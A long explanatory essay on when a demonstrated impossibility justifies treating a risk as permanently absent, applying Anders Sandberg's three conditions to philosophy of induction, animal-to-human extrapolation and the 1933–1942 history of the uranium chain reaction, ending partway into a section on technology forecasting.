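# When a Demonstrated Limitation Justifies Calling a Risk Permanently Absent

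## The inference from "not possible now" to "never a risk", and Sandberg's three conditions

An impossibility claim is a statement that something cannot happen. It may be based on failed trials, a calculation or a mathematical proof. Many such claims are about dangers, and people drop precautions because of them. Sometimes this is justified. For example, nobody needs to plan for accidents with perpetual-motion machines, because conservation of energy makes such machines impossible everywhere. In other cases, someone has shown only that something doesn't happen under the conditions examined so far, and others have then treated the danger as permanently absent.

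The reasoning has three steps. First, someone shows that a thing does not happen with certain materials, methods, scales and settings (the *known conditions*). Then someone, often a different person, assumes that the result holds under all conditions. Finally, because the thing will supposedly never happen, people permanently rule out the harm they feared from it. The evidence supports only the first step. The second extends the result to conditions that nobody examined, and the third assumes that the harm could not come about in some other way.

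Aflatoxins, poisons that certain moulds produce on spoiled food, cause cancer in rats, and people exposed to them have higher rates of cancer. But researchers found no cancer-causing effect in mice, as Trott recounts in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. The mouse studies were sound, but their results applied only to mice. A person who had only those results might have wrongly concluded that aflatoxins do not cause cancer, and then that people who eat mouldy food run no such risk.

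How far we can generalize from a limitation depends partly on how it was demonstrated. Repeated failure is the weakest ground. *A Material Theory of Induction* (John Norton, 2003) takes up the philosopher Deborah Mayo's notion of a severe test, which a false hypothesis would be very unlikely to pass. By that standard, a hundred failures are good evidence that something is impossible if the attempts would probably have succeeded had it been possible, but they are very weak evidence if the attempts were half-hearted or all alike.

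A calculation can also cover cases that nobody has tried, but it depends on its input numbers and on a complete list of the processes at work. For example, an engineer may correctly calculate that a steam engine cannot lift its own weight into the air, and the result holds for engines with that much power per kilogram.

A theorem's premises are its known conditions. The proof is certain for whatever satisfies them and has no bearing on anything else. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no procedure with a compass and an unmarked straightedge can divide every angle into three equal parts. That proof will always hold, but with two marks on the straightedge, a method that goes back to Archimedes can trisect any angle.

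The conclusions people draw also differ in strength. "Not now" is compatible with success next year. "Not by this method" can be permanent and still leave every other method open, as with trisecting an angle by compass and straightedge. "Not ever" covers all methods and all times. In policy, "not now" is a reason to postpone a precaution and keep watch, but only "not ever" is a reason to abandon it. Much of the trouble comes from people who demonstrate one of the weaker conclusions and then act as if they had shown "not ever".

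A similar error starts from ignorance. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* describes the argument that because nobody can predict anything about a situation, it will be fine. The essay recalls doctors who found no studies of whether the new coronavirus spread between humans and told the public to relax. Inferring "never a risk" from "not possible now" is a more respectable mistake, and harder to catch, because it starts from an actual result, often a good one.

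Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of arguments against worrying about artificial intelligence, list the step from "impossible" to "no preparation needed" as a recurring argument. They reply that many of today's AI systems would have seemed impossible a generation ago. This reply is too quick because many things that seemed impossible then are still impossible, and past errors don't show which present claims will fail. Identifying those requires a test that applies to a single claim.

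### The three conditions and how they combine

Anders Sandberg, a researcher on existential risk, proposed such a test in a short blog post, *Don't Worry*, named after a 1940 magazine article that dismissed fears of a nuclear chain reaction. The post is undated, but the text is from around November 2025. Sandberg notes at the top that it began as a Twitter thread, and he published a nearly identical thread on Bluesky on 5 November 2025 (Sandberg, 2025).

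Sandberg's general point is that solid evidence against something within known conditions does not extend reliably beyond them. He then lists what an argument of this kind needs in order to work. With short names, the conditions are:

- **Fixed conditions:** nobody can deliberately change the circumstances on which the limitation depends.
- **Smooth extension:** the result continues to hold outside the tested range, with no threshold or new mechanism that reverses it.
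- **Relevance:** the thing shown to be impossible is something the harm requires.

Sandberg joins the three conditions with "or", as if any one of them were enough. But he words the last one differently, saying that the impossibility "needs to be relevant to the risk". He cannot have meant that relevance alone is enough, because a limitation can be relevant to the risk and still disappear when someone changes the set-up.

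The best reading is that the argument needs relevance *and* at least one of the other two:

relevance AND (fixed conditions OR smooth extension)

Sandberg does not write this formula. It is an interpretation, but it follows from what the argument has to prove. Call the supposedly impossible event *E* and the feared harm *H*. Let *K* be the known conditions, and let *A* be the wider set of conditions that people could ever bring about. The argument must show that *H* never occurs in *A*. Relevance means that *H* cannot occur without *E*, so it is enough to show that *E* never occurs in *A*. The original demonstration has already shown this for *K*. It also holds for the rest of *A* if people can never bring about conditions outside *K*, so that *A* is no larger than *K* (fixed conditions), or if *E* stays impossible outside *K* (smooth extension). Either condition is enough, provided that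 relevance also holds.

Sandberg applies the test in this way. He writes that the argument in the nuclear case failed the conditions of fixed conditions and smooth extension, and he attributes its failure to both together. He allows that AI systems may always hallucinate, meaning that they will go on producing confident falsehoods, but he denies that safety follows. That argument fails only the relevance condition, which is enough to defeat it.

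A household example lets us check every combination of the three conditions. A small dog has jumped a hundred times at a kitchen shelf holding a chocolate bar, which is poisonous to dogs, and has never reached it. The owner concludes that chocolate will never poison the dog. Relevance holds if the shelf has the only chocolate in the house, and fails if the dog can reach another bar in a coat pocket. Conditions are fixed if the chairs, the only things the dog could climb on, are bolted to the floor far from the shelf. The result extends smoothly if the dog would fall short even from a chair.

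| Only chocolate is on the shelf (relevance) | Chairs bolted down (fixed conditions) | Falls short even from a chair (smooth extension) | Is the dog safe for good? | Verdict if any one condition is enough | Verdict if the argument needs all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | safe | safe |
| yes | yes | no | yes | safe | not shown |
| yes | no | yes | yes | safe | not shown |
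| yes | no | no | no | safe | not shown |
| no | yes | yes | no | safe | not shown |
| no | yes | no | no | safe | not shown |
| no | no | yes | no | safe | not shown |
| no | no | no | no | not shown | not shown |

The dog is safe only in the three rows that satisfy relevance and at least one of the other two conditions. An owner who treats any single condition as sufficient declares the dog safe in seven rows and is wrong in four of them. An owner who requires all three never wrongly declares the dog safe, but rejects two good arguments.

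Sandberg's short list leaves implicit that the "or" applies to each possible change separately. The argument holds only if, for every way of altering the set-up, either nobody can make that change or the limitation survives it. Suppose the kitchen has a stool, which anyone can move but which is too low to help, and a ladder, which is high enough but sits behind a door that nobody can open. The conditions are not fixed, since the stool can be moved, and the result does not extend everywhere, since the ladder would defeat it. The dog is still safe, because neither change is both available and effective.

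That is why the word "deliberately" matters in the definition of fixed conditions. A chair rarely ends up under a shelf by chance, so years of observation might never capture it, but a person who wants the dog on the shelf will put one there right away. Sandberg makes the point about technology in general: "The natural state is not a reliable indicator of the technical state." Engineers search for conditions that work rather than sampling them at random.

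### Why relevance is a separate condition

Fixed conditions and smooth extension both concern how far an impossibility reaches, but however far it reaches, it can't rule out a risk unless it is also relevant to that risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, collected what he calls harmless supernova fallacies, which are patterns of reasoning that would "prove" almost anything harmless, even an exploding star. One of them, "bounded, therefore harmless", is the reasoning that a fireproof suit will be enough protection from a supernova because the laws of physics prevent it from releasing infinite energy.

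That premise is as strong as an impossibility claim can be. Nobody can change the laws of physics, and the limit holds at every scale and in every place, so the premise satisfies both fixed conditions and smooth extension. The person in the suit still dies, because a supernova can kill with a large but finite amount of energy. Another item on the list, that a supernova cannot burn hot enough to sear through time, has the same defect. The claim is true, but a supernova can kill someone without doing that.

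A demonstrated impossibility may be irrelevant to a risk because the harm needs much less than the thing shown to be impossible, as it does here. It may also be irrelevant because the harm can come about another way, as with the chocolate in the coat pocket. In both cases, the remedy is to list the minimum the harm requires and check whether the impossible thing is on the list. Words such as "infinite" and "perfect" in an impossibility claim are a reason for suspicion, since few harms require anything infinite or perfect.

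Yudkowsky's list also includes a warning against misreading smooth extension. In "continuous, therefore harmless", someone observes that temperature rises without any sharp point at which heat becomes "super", and infers that better versions of existing heat-resistant materials will protect the wearer. The temperature does rise smoothly, but the protection does not continue with it, because every material fails at some temperature. The limitation itself has to extend, and a gradual change in some underlying quantity does not guarantee that it will.

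### Clarke's two failures

Sandberg considers the error related to two that the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke described in *Profiles of the Future* (1962; Sandberg cites a 1982 edition). SF Gateway's *From the Archives* (2014) lists the book's first two essays as "The Failure of Nerve" and "The Failure of Imagination".

A failure of nerve occurs when a forecaster has the necessary facts but refuses to accept the conclusion they support. In an extract in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), Clarke gives the example of the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who "proved" that flight was impossible when the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print. A failure of imagination occurs when a forecaster does not allow for anything outside what is already known. Clarke's example is the chief engineer of the British post office, who supposedly said that Americans might need the telephone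 but that Britain had plenty of messenger boys.

Failures of nerve and failures of imagination correspond loosely to different ways of getting Sandberg's conditions wrong. A forecaster without nerve treats conditions as fixed even though published work already points to how someone could change them. A forecaster without imagination assumes smooth extension because they cannot think of a threshold or new mechanism that would interrupt it. The fit is far from exact, since the postal engineer made no impossibility claim at all. Careful reading and arithmetic can correct a failure of nerve, but a forecaster who has checked everything known may still suffer a failure of imagination, because the missing fact has not been discovered yet.

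### What entitles anyone to extend a result

Smooth extension is the hardest of the three conditions to establish because it concerns cases that nobody has examined. It is an instance of the problem of induction, the problem of explaining how observations of some cases can support a belief about others. Norton compares two inferences: some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, therefore all do, and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, therefore all do. Both have the form "some A's are B's, therefore all A's are B's", but chemists readily rely on the inference about bismuth, while nobody should rely on the one about wax.

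Norton argues that the difference lies in facts about the materials. Samples of a chemical element are generally uniform in their physical properties, and that fact justifies generalizing from a few samples to all. He writes "generally" because there are exceptions, such as sulfur, which has several solid forms with different melting points. "Wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, and no corresponding fact holds for them. Limiting the general rule to uniform classes does not repair it, Norton argues, because he finds no way to define "uniform" without mentioning particular facts, except as "the kind of class for which the rule works". He sums up his conclusion as "All induction is local", meaning that no universal rule of induction exists and each inference is justified by facts about its own domain.

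For impossibility claims, this means that the number of failures does not settle whether a limitation extends beyond the cases tested. A hundred jumps from the kitchen floor, or ten thousand, don't show what would happen if the dog jumped from a chair. That depends on how high the dog can jump and how high the chair is. Someone who claims that a limitation extends smoothly therefore needs to explain why the thing fails and why that reason still holds outside the tested range. Under Norton's theory, one can also reduce the risk of error by investigating the fact that licenses the inference.

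Norton, however, holds that the licensing facts justify an induction whether or not the scientist is aware of them. That may be acceptable in a theory of justification, but it is of little use to a person deciding whether to drop a precaution, who cannot tell an unknown licence from a missing one. A reply to Norton, *The Facts of the Matter* (2022), adds that central disputes about induction depend on judgments about its proper standards and aims, as well as on facts. The dog's owner and a vet might agree on every measurement in the kitchen and still disagree about how sure one should be before leaving the dog alone. The stricter standard is easier to defend when a wrong "never" would do far more harm than a needless precaution.

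Daniel Steel, another philosopher of science, examined the same difficulty in extrapolating from laboratory animals to people. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008) he rejects what he calls simple induction, the policy of extrapolating a result unless there is a specific reason not to. Trott points out that this policy perversely gives people more freedom to extrapolate the less they know about the two populations, because they will have fewer reasons not to. The drug benoxaprofen illustrates the danger. It did well in trials on people aged 18 to 65 but killed a significant number of elderly patients in routine use. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) takes this example from the philosopher John Worrall.

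The obvious improvement is to check that the target resembles the model in the respects that matter, but this leads to what Steel calls the *extrapolator's circle*, in which one seems to need the answer before one is entitled to infer it. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, illustrates the circle with a causal chain. Suppose that in the tested population X causes Z and Z causes Y. To extend "X causes Y" to a new population, one would like to know that the same chain operates there. But anyone who has established both links in the new population already knows that X causes Y there, so the original study is redundant.

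Steel's solution is *comparative process tracing*. Researchers first work out the mechanism step by step in the model. They then compare it with the target only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ significantly. Stages close to the final outcome are especially useful to compare, because an earlier difference matters only if it leads to a later one. Partial knowledge of the target can therefore be enough.

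Aflatoxin is his main example. The body processes it in two phases. Phase I is similar in mice, rats and humans, though faster in mice. In phase II, mice detoxify the product very effectively, while rats and humans do not. The rat is therefore the better guide to humans, and researchers could establish this without giving anyone cancer. The comparison also shows that generalising from mice was a mistake because their phase II detoxification protected them. Researchers who knew this could check whether people had the same protection, but they would not have known to check from a record of healthy mice alone.

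An impossibility claim, however, is harder to establish by this method than the claim in Steel's example. *Comparative process tracing* (Russo, 2009) summarises his theorem, which concerns positive claims. If a substance causes cancer in rats by a mechanism whose branches do not work against one another, then it also causes cancer in humans, provided that the mechanism is intact in at least some of them. One working path is enough to establish such a claim. To conclude that a substance never causes cancer, one must know that every path is blocked in everyone, including paths that nobody has thought of.

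Unsuspected paths are common. Howick and colleagues describe drugs that doctors gave to heart patients because they suppressed extra heartbeats, which doctors believed could cause sudden death. A trial then assigned 1,827 heart attack survivors to one of three such drugs or a placebo. The investigators stopped the drugs after ten months. Of the patients on two of them, 4.5 per cent had died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, against 1.2 per cent on placebo. The drugs had set off a second mechanism that nobody was looking for. Howick and colleagues still think that knowledge of mechanisms can make extrapolation less risky, but they deny that it can solve the problem.

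Human intervention can also change the mechanism itself. Steel takes an example from the anthropologist James Scott. An irrigation project in a Malaysian village made two rice crops a year possible, and at first even the poorest villagers, who lived by wage labour, were better off. But with two crops, the first had to be harvested quickly, so landowners began to rent combine harvesters, and wages for field labour fell. Someone who understood the old village economy perfectly could still have predicted wrongly, because the project changed the arrangement that the prediction relied on. In Sandberg's terms, a change to the conditions had brought in a new mechanism.

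Khosrowi identifies predictive extrapolation as the situation in which Steel's answer is weakest. The aflatoxin case was what he calls attributive extrapolation, because people had already eaten the mould and some had developed liver cancer, and the open question was whether the mould had caused the cancer. In predictive extrapolation, neither the intervention nor its effect has yet occurred in the target, so there is no late stage of the process to inspect. His criticism concerns the statistical data that economists prefer, and he suggests that qualitative evidence about how the target works might fill the gap. "Never a risk" is an extreme predictive claim, since its target includes arrangements that nobody has built. A person can still identify the step that stops the process today and ask whether anyone could get past it.

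## The uranium chain reaction, 1933 to 1942

At the start of the 1930s, physicists knew that atomic nuclei hold far more energy than any chemical fuel, but every method they had for releasing it used more energy than it produced. On 2 December 1942, a team in Chicago started a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium. In the years between, some leading physicists gave reasons why this would not happen. Several of those reasons were valid but incomplete, which makes the case more instructive than a list of foolish predictions.

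### Rutherford's "moonshine"

Ernest Rutherford, who directed the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, was the leading nuclear physicist of his day. In 1932 his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton fired protons at lithium and split its nuclei. Each split released about 17 million electron volts (a unit of energy for single particles), and newspapers promised the end of manual labour. Rutherford disagreed. *Nuclear Fission*, a history of how scientists reacted to the discovery (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), quotes his later explanation that only about one proton in 100 million struck a nucleus. Even at 20,000 electron volts per proton, the lowest figure he mentioned, the machine would have to supply more than 100,000 times as much energy as the reactions released.

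In September 1933 Rutherford told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who hoped to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was "talking moonshine". This was a "not now" claim, and it was correct. People who repeat it often leave out the condition. In *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard*, the physicist Herbert Anderson, who joined the work on chain reactions in 1939, quotes a newspaper version in which anyone who talks of releasing atomic energy on an industrial scale is talking moonshine, with no mention of present means or knowledge.

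In January 1936 Rutherford said that slow neutrons would open up new possibilities if someone could find a way to produce them in quantity with little energy. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had been more exact in 1934. He thought that charged particles such as protons offered little hope, but that if somebody found a reaction in which a neutron released more neutrons, "one is all set". Both men tied their pessimism to a particular obstacle, so a listener could tell what discovery would overturn it.

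Rutherford also privately told a friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, not to worry about atoms disintegrating on a large scale, because if this were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". This is an argument from nature's record, the inference that a process is impossible or harmless because nature has not produced it, or has produced it without harm. It is weaker than the calculation about protons because it doesn't identify an obstacle that anyone could check.

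In the late 1920s the American physicist Robert Millikan reassured the public in stronger terms, declaring that "man is powerless to do any titanic physical damage" with nuclear energy. He based this on measurements of atomic masses, which showed that only the heavy elements would release energy by breaking up. These elements make up less than one per cent of all matter, but as Badash and colleagues point out, one per cent of the Earth's minable crust is a very large amount of material. Millikan had shown that most matter cannot serve as nuclear fuel, which did not rule out a disaster using the rest.

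### Szilard's idea and the discovery of fission

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, was in London when he read about Rutherford's speech, and it annoyed him. According to Anderson, he was crossing a street when he thought of a way around the difficulty. If some element released two neutrons whenever one neutron split a nucleus, those two could split two more nuclei and release four, and so on. Nobody would have to accelerate anything, because the reaction would produce its own projectiles, and nuclei would not repel them because neutrons carry no electric charge. Rutherford's arithmetic would still be right for beams of protons, but it would not apply to this process.

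Szilard did not know of any such element. He applied for a patent in 1934, with beryllium as his candidate, and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Beryllium proved unsuitable. Leading physicists in Britain thought his chain reaction unworkable. Weart confirms in *Scientists with a secret*, a history of the attempts to keep this research quiet, that they were right about the mechanisms Szilard was then considering. Szilard turned to indium, which failed too. In his recollections, *America 1938 through November 1940*, he says that he then gave up the idea of a chain reaction altogether. His letter asking the Admiralty to withdraw the patent is dated 21 December 1938.

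Anderson dates the discovery of fission to the next day. In Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element about half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the neutron had split the uranium nucleus into two large pieces, releasing about 200 million electron volts. When Szilard heard of this in January 1939, he cabled London to disregard his letter.

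The next question was whether a splitting uranium nucleus also releases neutrons. A colleague in Copenhagen suggested to Frisch that it might, and that a chain reaction might follow. Frisch concluded that this could not be so, because uranium ore exists, and if fission released enough neutrons, the deposits would presumably have consumed themselves. He had good evidence that no runaway reaction is under way in ore in the ground, but this did not show that fission releases too few neutrons, because something else in the ore could be absorbing them.

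Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University in New York, was sceptical too. Szilard wanted physicists to keep any results on neutrons secret from Germany and asked Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, to propose this to Fermi. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him to explain, he said that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", which he put at ten per cent when Rabi pressed him. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". According to Weart, Fermi was sceptical because he thought fission was unlikely to release enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction.

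Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that the reaction would work and taking every precaution. They could therefore have disagreed about what to do even if they agreed that the probability was ten per cent.

### Counting neutrons

On 3 March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn exposed uranium to slow neutrons and looked for fast ones, which could only have come from fission. They found about two for each neutron absorbed. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski estimated 3.5 neutrons per fission, above the true average of about 2.5.

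A chain reaction needs more than a surplus of neutrons, because some escape from the material and others end up in nuclei that do not split. Write *n* for the average number of neutrons that each fission releases, and *q* for the fraction of them that go on to cause another fission. The *multiplication factor*, *k*, is the average number of new fissions caused by each fission:

k = n × q

The chain can sustain itself only if *k* is at least 1. If each fission releases two neutrons, half of them must cause another fission, whereas fewer than a third are enough if it releases 3.5. The Columbia estimate therefore made a chain reaction look barely possible, while the French one made it look quite likely. The true value is 2.5, so 40 per cent of the neutrons must cause another fission.

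If *k* is 0.9, then 100 fissions cause 90 more, which cause 81, and so on down to nothing. A single fission and all the fissions that descend from it total 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *k*) as long as *k* is below 1.

| k | Total fissions from a single first one | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | stops almost at once |
| 0.9 | 10 | dies out |
| 0.99 | 100 | dies out slowly |
| 1.01 | no limit | each generation is 1 per cent larger, so the 1,000th is about 21,000 times the first |

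Individual neutrons behave the same way when *k* is 0.99 as when it is 1.01. Making the materials slightly purer still raises *k* only slightly, but once *k* passes 1, a chain reaction that used to die out grows. An experimenter could see the reaction stop in a hundred arrangements with *k* below 1 and wrongly predict that it would stop in the next one.

The table also shows that a chain yielding 100 fissions before it stops is much closer to the threshold than one yielding two. An experimenter can therefore work out how much improvement the reaction still needs by measuring how far it gets, but not from a report that it "dies out."

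### The French experiment and Harrington's article

Joliot's group, now with the theorist Francis Perrin, put a large mass of uranium under ordinary water and placed a neutron source inside it. They compared the neutron counts with and without uranium and found that fissions were causing further fissions, but *k* was below 1, so the chain died out. The group reported this in the autumn of 1939 as evidence of a chain reaction.

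In May 1940 *Scientific American* published an article about the experiment titled "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen" (Harrington, 1940). It reported the group's reservation that the result might hold only for their own set-up, but added in the next sentence that most scientists thought it "very likely true in general" (quoted in Sandberg, *Don’t Worry*). The article thus extended a result about one tank of uranium and water to uranium in general.

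Harrington may also have misjudged what most scientists thought. A year earlier, in May 1939, Adler and von Halban had written in *Control of the Chain Reaction involved in Fission of the Uranium Nucleus* that a self-perpetuating chain seemed possible, and had warned that a system rich in uranium might explode. Joliot's group took out three patents that same month, including one for a device to produce energy (La Radioactivité, *A nuclear phenomenon that escaped the hands of physicists*). Two published reviews of the year's research, one by Frisch, mentioned the possibility of an explosive chain reaction. A Science News headline from February 1940, *Long-Sought Chain Reaction in Fission of Uranium Found*, gave readers almost the opposite impression from Harrington's. In a more recent history, Nesvizhevsky and Villain (2017) credit Joliot, Halban and Kowarski with demonstrating the chain reaction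 that Szilard had suggested.

Many physicists did doubt that anyone could build a bomb. Weart considers the French and others "entirely correct" about the kind of bomb they had in mind at the time, a mass of many tons of natural uranium. Harrington may have mistaken doubts about the bomb for doubts about the chain reaction.

Harrington also lacked some of the most important evidence. In the spring of 1940, physicists in the United States and Britain found that graphite would work where ordinary water had failed, that a reactor could make a new fissile element, and that a bomb would need far less uranium than they had assumed, if it was the right isotope. They kept these results secret. A careful reader of the journals would have learned of the failure in Paris but not of the results that made it obsolete. This problem can arise with any dangerous technology, because people who find a way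 past a limitation may have good reason not to publish it.

### Why the French chain died out

In Sandberg's summary, Harrington's explanation is that the neutrons from fission move too fast to interact much with other atoms, so their number dwindles. According to the modern notes to her article on the website Fermat's Library, the cause was the water, which absorbed too many neutrons. The difference matters because the water could be replaced, whereas speed would seem to be a problem with uranium itself, since all fission neutrons start out fast.

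Natural uranium has two main isotopes, or forms of the element with different masses. More than 99 per cent is uranium-238, and about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 very easily. Fast neutrons can split uranium-238, but most of them lose energy in collisions before they do so, and uranium-238 then tends to absorb them without splitting. A dry lump of natural uranium therefore cannot sustain a chain reaction, however large it is, and Harrington's explanation is roughly right for that case.

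But the French uranium was under water, and water slows neutrons. A hydrogen nucleus has almost the same mass as a neutron, so a neutron loses much of its speed when it hits one, as a billiard ball does when it hits another. About 18 such collisions slow it fully. A material that slows neutrons this way is called a *moderator*. The water largely solved the problem of speed but created another, because hydrogen also absorbs slow neutrons.

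Natural uranium leaves little room for such losses. By modern values, each slow neutron it absorbs yields only about 1.3 new ones, because uranium-238 absorbs many without splitting. If more than about a quarter of the neutrons are lost elsewhere, *k* falls below 1. Uranium-238 also absorbs some neutrons while they are still slowing down, because it captures those at certain intermediate speeds especially strongly, which is called resonance absorption. In the French tank, the hydrogen absorbed too many of the rest.

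Fermi, Szilard and Anderson ran into the same obstacle in the summer of 1939. They packed uranium oxide into tin cans and put the cans in a tank of water with dissolved manganese. Manganese becomes radioactive when it absorbs neutrons, so it served as a counter. Szilard recalled that they thought at first they had shown that uranium and water could sustain a chain reaction. Then the physicist George Placzek visited and pointed out their mistake. Anderson writes that the experiment made it clear that hydrogen absorbs too many neutrons for a chain reaction with natural uranium. They also realized from the experiment that gathering the uranium into lumps would reduce resonance absorption.

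The group thus had a negative result much like the French one, and they took it to mean that this moderator would not work. On 8 July 1939, less than a week after they submitted their paper, Szilard wrote to Fermi that they should start a large experiment with carbon without delay. This was ten months before Harrington's article appeared.

### How physicists changed the conditions

Good alternatives to water were already known. Delime (2022), a history of the French group, recounts that Halban spent a year in Copenhagen from late 1936, working with Frisch and Jörgen Koch. They found that deuterium (the heavy form of hydrogen), carbon and oxygen all capture far fewer slow neutrons than ordinary hydrogen does. By modern measurements, an atom of ordinary hydrogen absorbs slow neutrons about 100 times as readily as an atom of carbon and more than 600 times as readily as an atom of deuterium.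 So Halban, a member of the French group, and Frisch had helped identify deuterium and carbon, the two materials that would later make reactors work.

In early 1940, one and a half tons of graphite, a form of carbon, arrived at Columbia. Fermi and Anderson stacked the bricks into a pile with a neutron source inside and used rhodium foils as detectors. The radioactivity that neutrons produce in rhodium halves every 44 seconds, so Fermi had to grab each foil and run down the corridor to the counter in his office. They found that the graphite absorbed very few neutrons.

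By September 1941 the group had enough material to test uranium and graphite together, in a column eight feet square and eleven feet high. This was far too small to sustain a chain reaction, since many neutrons would leak out through the sides. Fermi put a neutron source near the bottom and measured how quickly the number of neutrons fell with height. By comparing this with the fall that leakage alone would cause, he calculated that *k* would be 0.87 in a much larger structure of the same kind.

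A chain with that value yields fewer than eight fissions and stops. This was another failure, but the group found it encouraging. Anderson says they could think of enough improvements in purity, geometry and density to expect a value above 1. Fermi, too, was extrapolating from a reaction that died out, but he had measured the quantity that decides the outcome and knew what would raise it.

The work moved to Chicago, where the group built the first full pile in a squash court under the stands of a football field. Arthur Compton, who directed the project, could not see how a true nuclear explosion could occur. But he worried that some unforeseen phenomenon might appear at energies much greater than anyone had handled before, and he worried about having radioactive material in the middle of a city. He decided not to ask the university's president for permission because he thought the president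 would have had to refuse.

The builders worked day and night shifts, adding layers of graphite and uranium and using strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons strongly, to suppress the reaction. As they built, they measured the neutron activity, and Fermi used the readings to predict the size at which the pile would sustain itself. They reached that size with the 57th layer, on the night of 1 December 1942. The next day they pulled out the last cadmium strip in stages, and after each one Fermi checked the increase in neutron activity against his prediction. When the clicks of the counter had merged into a roar, Fermi announced that the pile had "gone critical", let it run for a few minutes and shut it down.

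The fuel was still natural uranium, and fission released neutrons at the same speeds as in Paris, but the moderator, purity, arrangement and size were different. Heavy water, in which deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen, also worked as a moderator. Joliot led the start-up of the reactor ZOÉ in 1948 (Radvanyi, 2009, *Frédéric Joliot-Curie and the first French atomic reactor*). ZOÉ used uranium oxide in heavy water, so it was close to a repeat of the 1939 experiment with heavy water in place of ordinary water, and Harrington's explanation gives no reason to expect it to work.

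Physicists also changed the uranium by increasing its share of the rare isotope uranium-235. In February 1939 Niels Bohr had proposed that slow neutrons split only this isotope, and tests on tiny separated samples confirmed it a year later. Uranium with more of the isotope would sustain a chain reaction much more easily. Bohr still thought a bomb was out of the question, because separating enough uranium-235 would "take the entire efforts of a country". The United States then spent two billion dollars on the project. Bohr's estimate of the effort was reasonable, but he had assumed that no country would make it.

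In the spring of 1940 Frisch, by then in Birmingham, calculated with Rudolf Peierls that a bomb would need only kilograms of uranium-235, not the tons of uranium others had imagined. No ore contains pure uranium-235, so the survival of ore deposits, which had reassured Frisch a year earlier, had no bearing on whether such a bomb could work.

Finally, Louis Turner at Princeton saw that uranium-238, which had seemed only an obstacle, would turn into a new element when it absorbed neutrons in a reactor. He predicted that this element, now called plutonium, would undergo fission. Szilard admitted that neither he nor Fermi had thought of it. Replacing the water had taken only published measurements and some money, but Turner's idea required physicists to think of a material that nobody had ever seen.

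### The German graphite measurement

German physicists also considered graphite as a moderator, but in January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen reported that carbon absorbed too many neutrons to work. According to Weart, the German project then abandoned carbon and relied on heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. He suggests that the course of the war might conceivably have been different if Fermi had published his own absorption value for carbon, as he wanted to.

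The usual explanation for the mistake is impurities. An atom of boron absorbs slow neutrons about 200,000 times as readily as an atom of carbon, so five boron atoms per million are enough to double the absorption of a block of graphite. The measurement may have been accurate for the graphite tested, but the error was to treat it as a property of carbon. Industrial graphite varies from sample to sample like the wax in Norton's example, even though carbon itself is uniform like the bismuth. At Columbia, Szilard pressed manufacturers for the purest graphite they could make, and the group tested every batch.

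Many accounts make Bothe's error the turning point of the German reactor programme, but Mark Walker, a historian of that programme, gives it less weight. The physicist Wilhelm Hanle had realised that impurities could account for Bothe's result and told the army so, but officials judged that sufficiently pure graphite would be too expensive and preferred heavy water. If Walker is right, the Germans knew that they could purify the graphite but decided against it because of the cost, and later writers mistook that decision for a belief that graphite could not work.

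### Oklo and the argument from nature's record

Rutherford and Frisch also wrongly assumed that no nuclear chain reaction had ever occurred naturally on Earth. In 1972 French analysts noticed that uranium from the Oklo mine in Gabon contained slightly less uranium-235 than normal. Some of the uranium-235 had undergone fission nearly two billion years ago in natural reactors inside the ore.

Uranium-235 decays faster than uranium-238, so its share of natural uranium was higher in the past. At the time of the Oklo reactors it was about 3 per cent, similar to the fuel of many modern power stations. Ordinary water can act as the moderator for fuel that rich, and groundwater was seeping through the deposit. The reaction ran intermittently for hundreds of thousands of years, stopping when its heat drove the water out and restarting when the water returned. The chemist Paul Kuroda had calculated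 in 1956 that ancient ore could have behaved this way.

Rutherford had said that if such a thing were feasible, it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet. A chain reaction had happened, at Oklo, but it left no obvious sign. Frisch had reasoned that deposits capable of a chain reaction would no longer be there, but miners were digging up the Oklo ore in the 1970s. Both men expected a chain reaction to leave traces of a catastrophe. The one at Oklo left only a small discrepancy in the proportions of two isotopes, which nobody could have noticed without precise instruments and a reason to look.

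Oklo refutes only part of what Rutherford believed. He was reassuring his friend about runaway disintegration, and the Earth's survival is some evidence that uranium in the ground does not cause a planet-destroying explosion. But it tells us nothing about what people can do with uranium after mining, purifying and rearranging it. The natural record can support a sound argument when the same process has already occurred in nature under harsher conditions, as physicists later argued about particle colliders.

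### What one famous failure can show

Writers on risk often use this story to warn against trusting experts who say "never". The philosopher Toby Ord does so in his book *The Precipice*, as does Yudkowsky in an essay on artificial intelligence. In *Failures in technology forecasting*, a reply to both, Michael Aird agrees with many of their conclusions but finds the evidence weaker than it looks.

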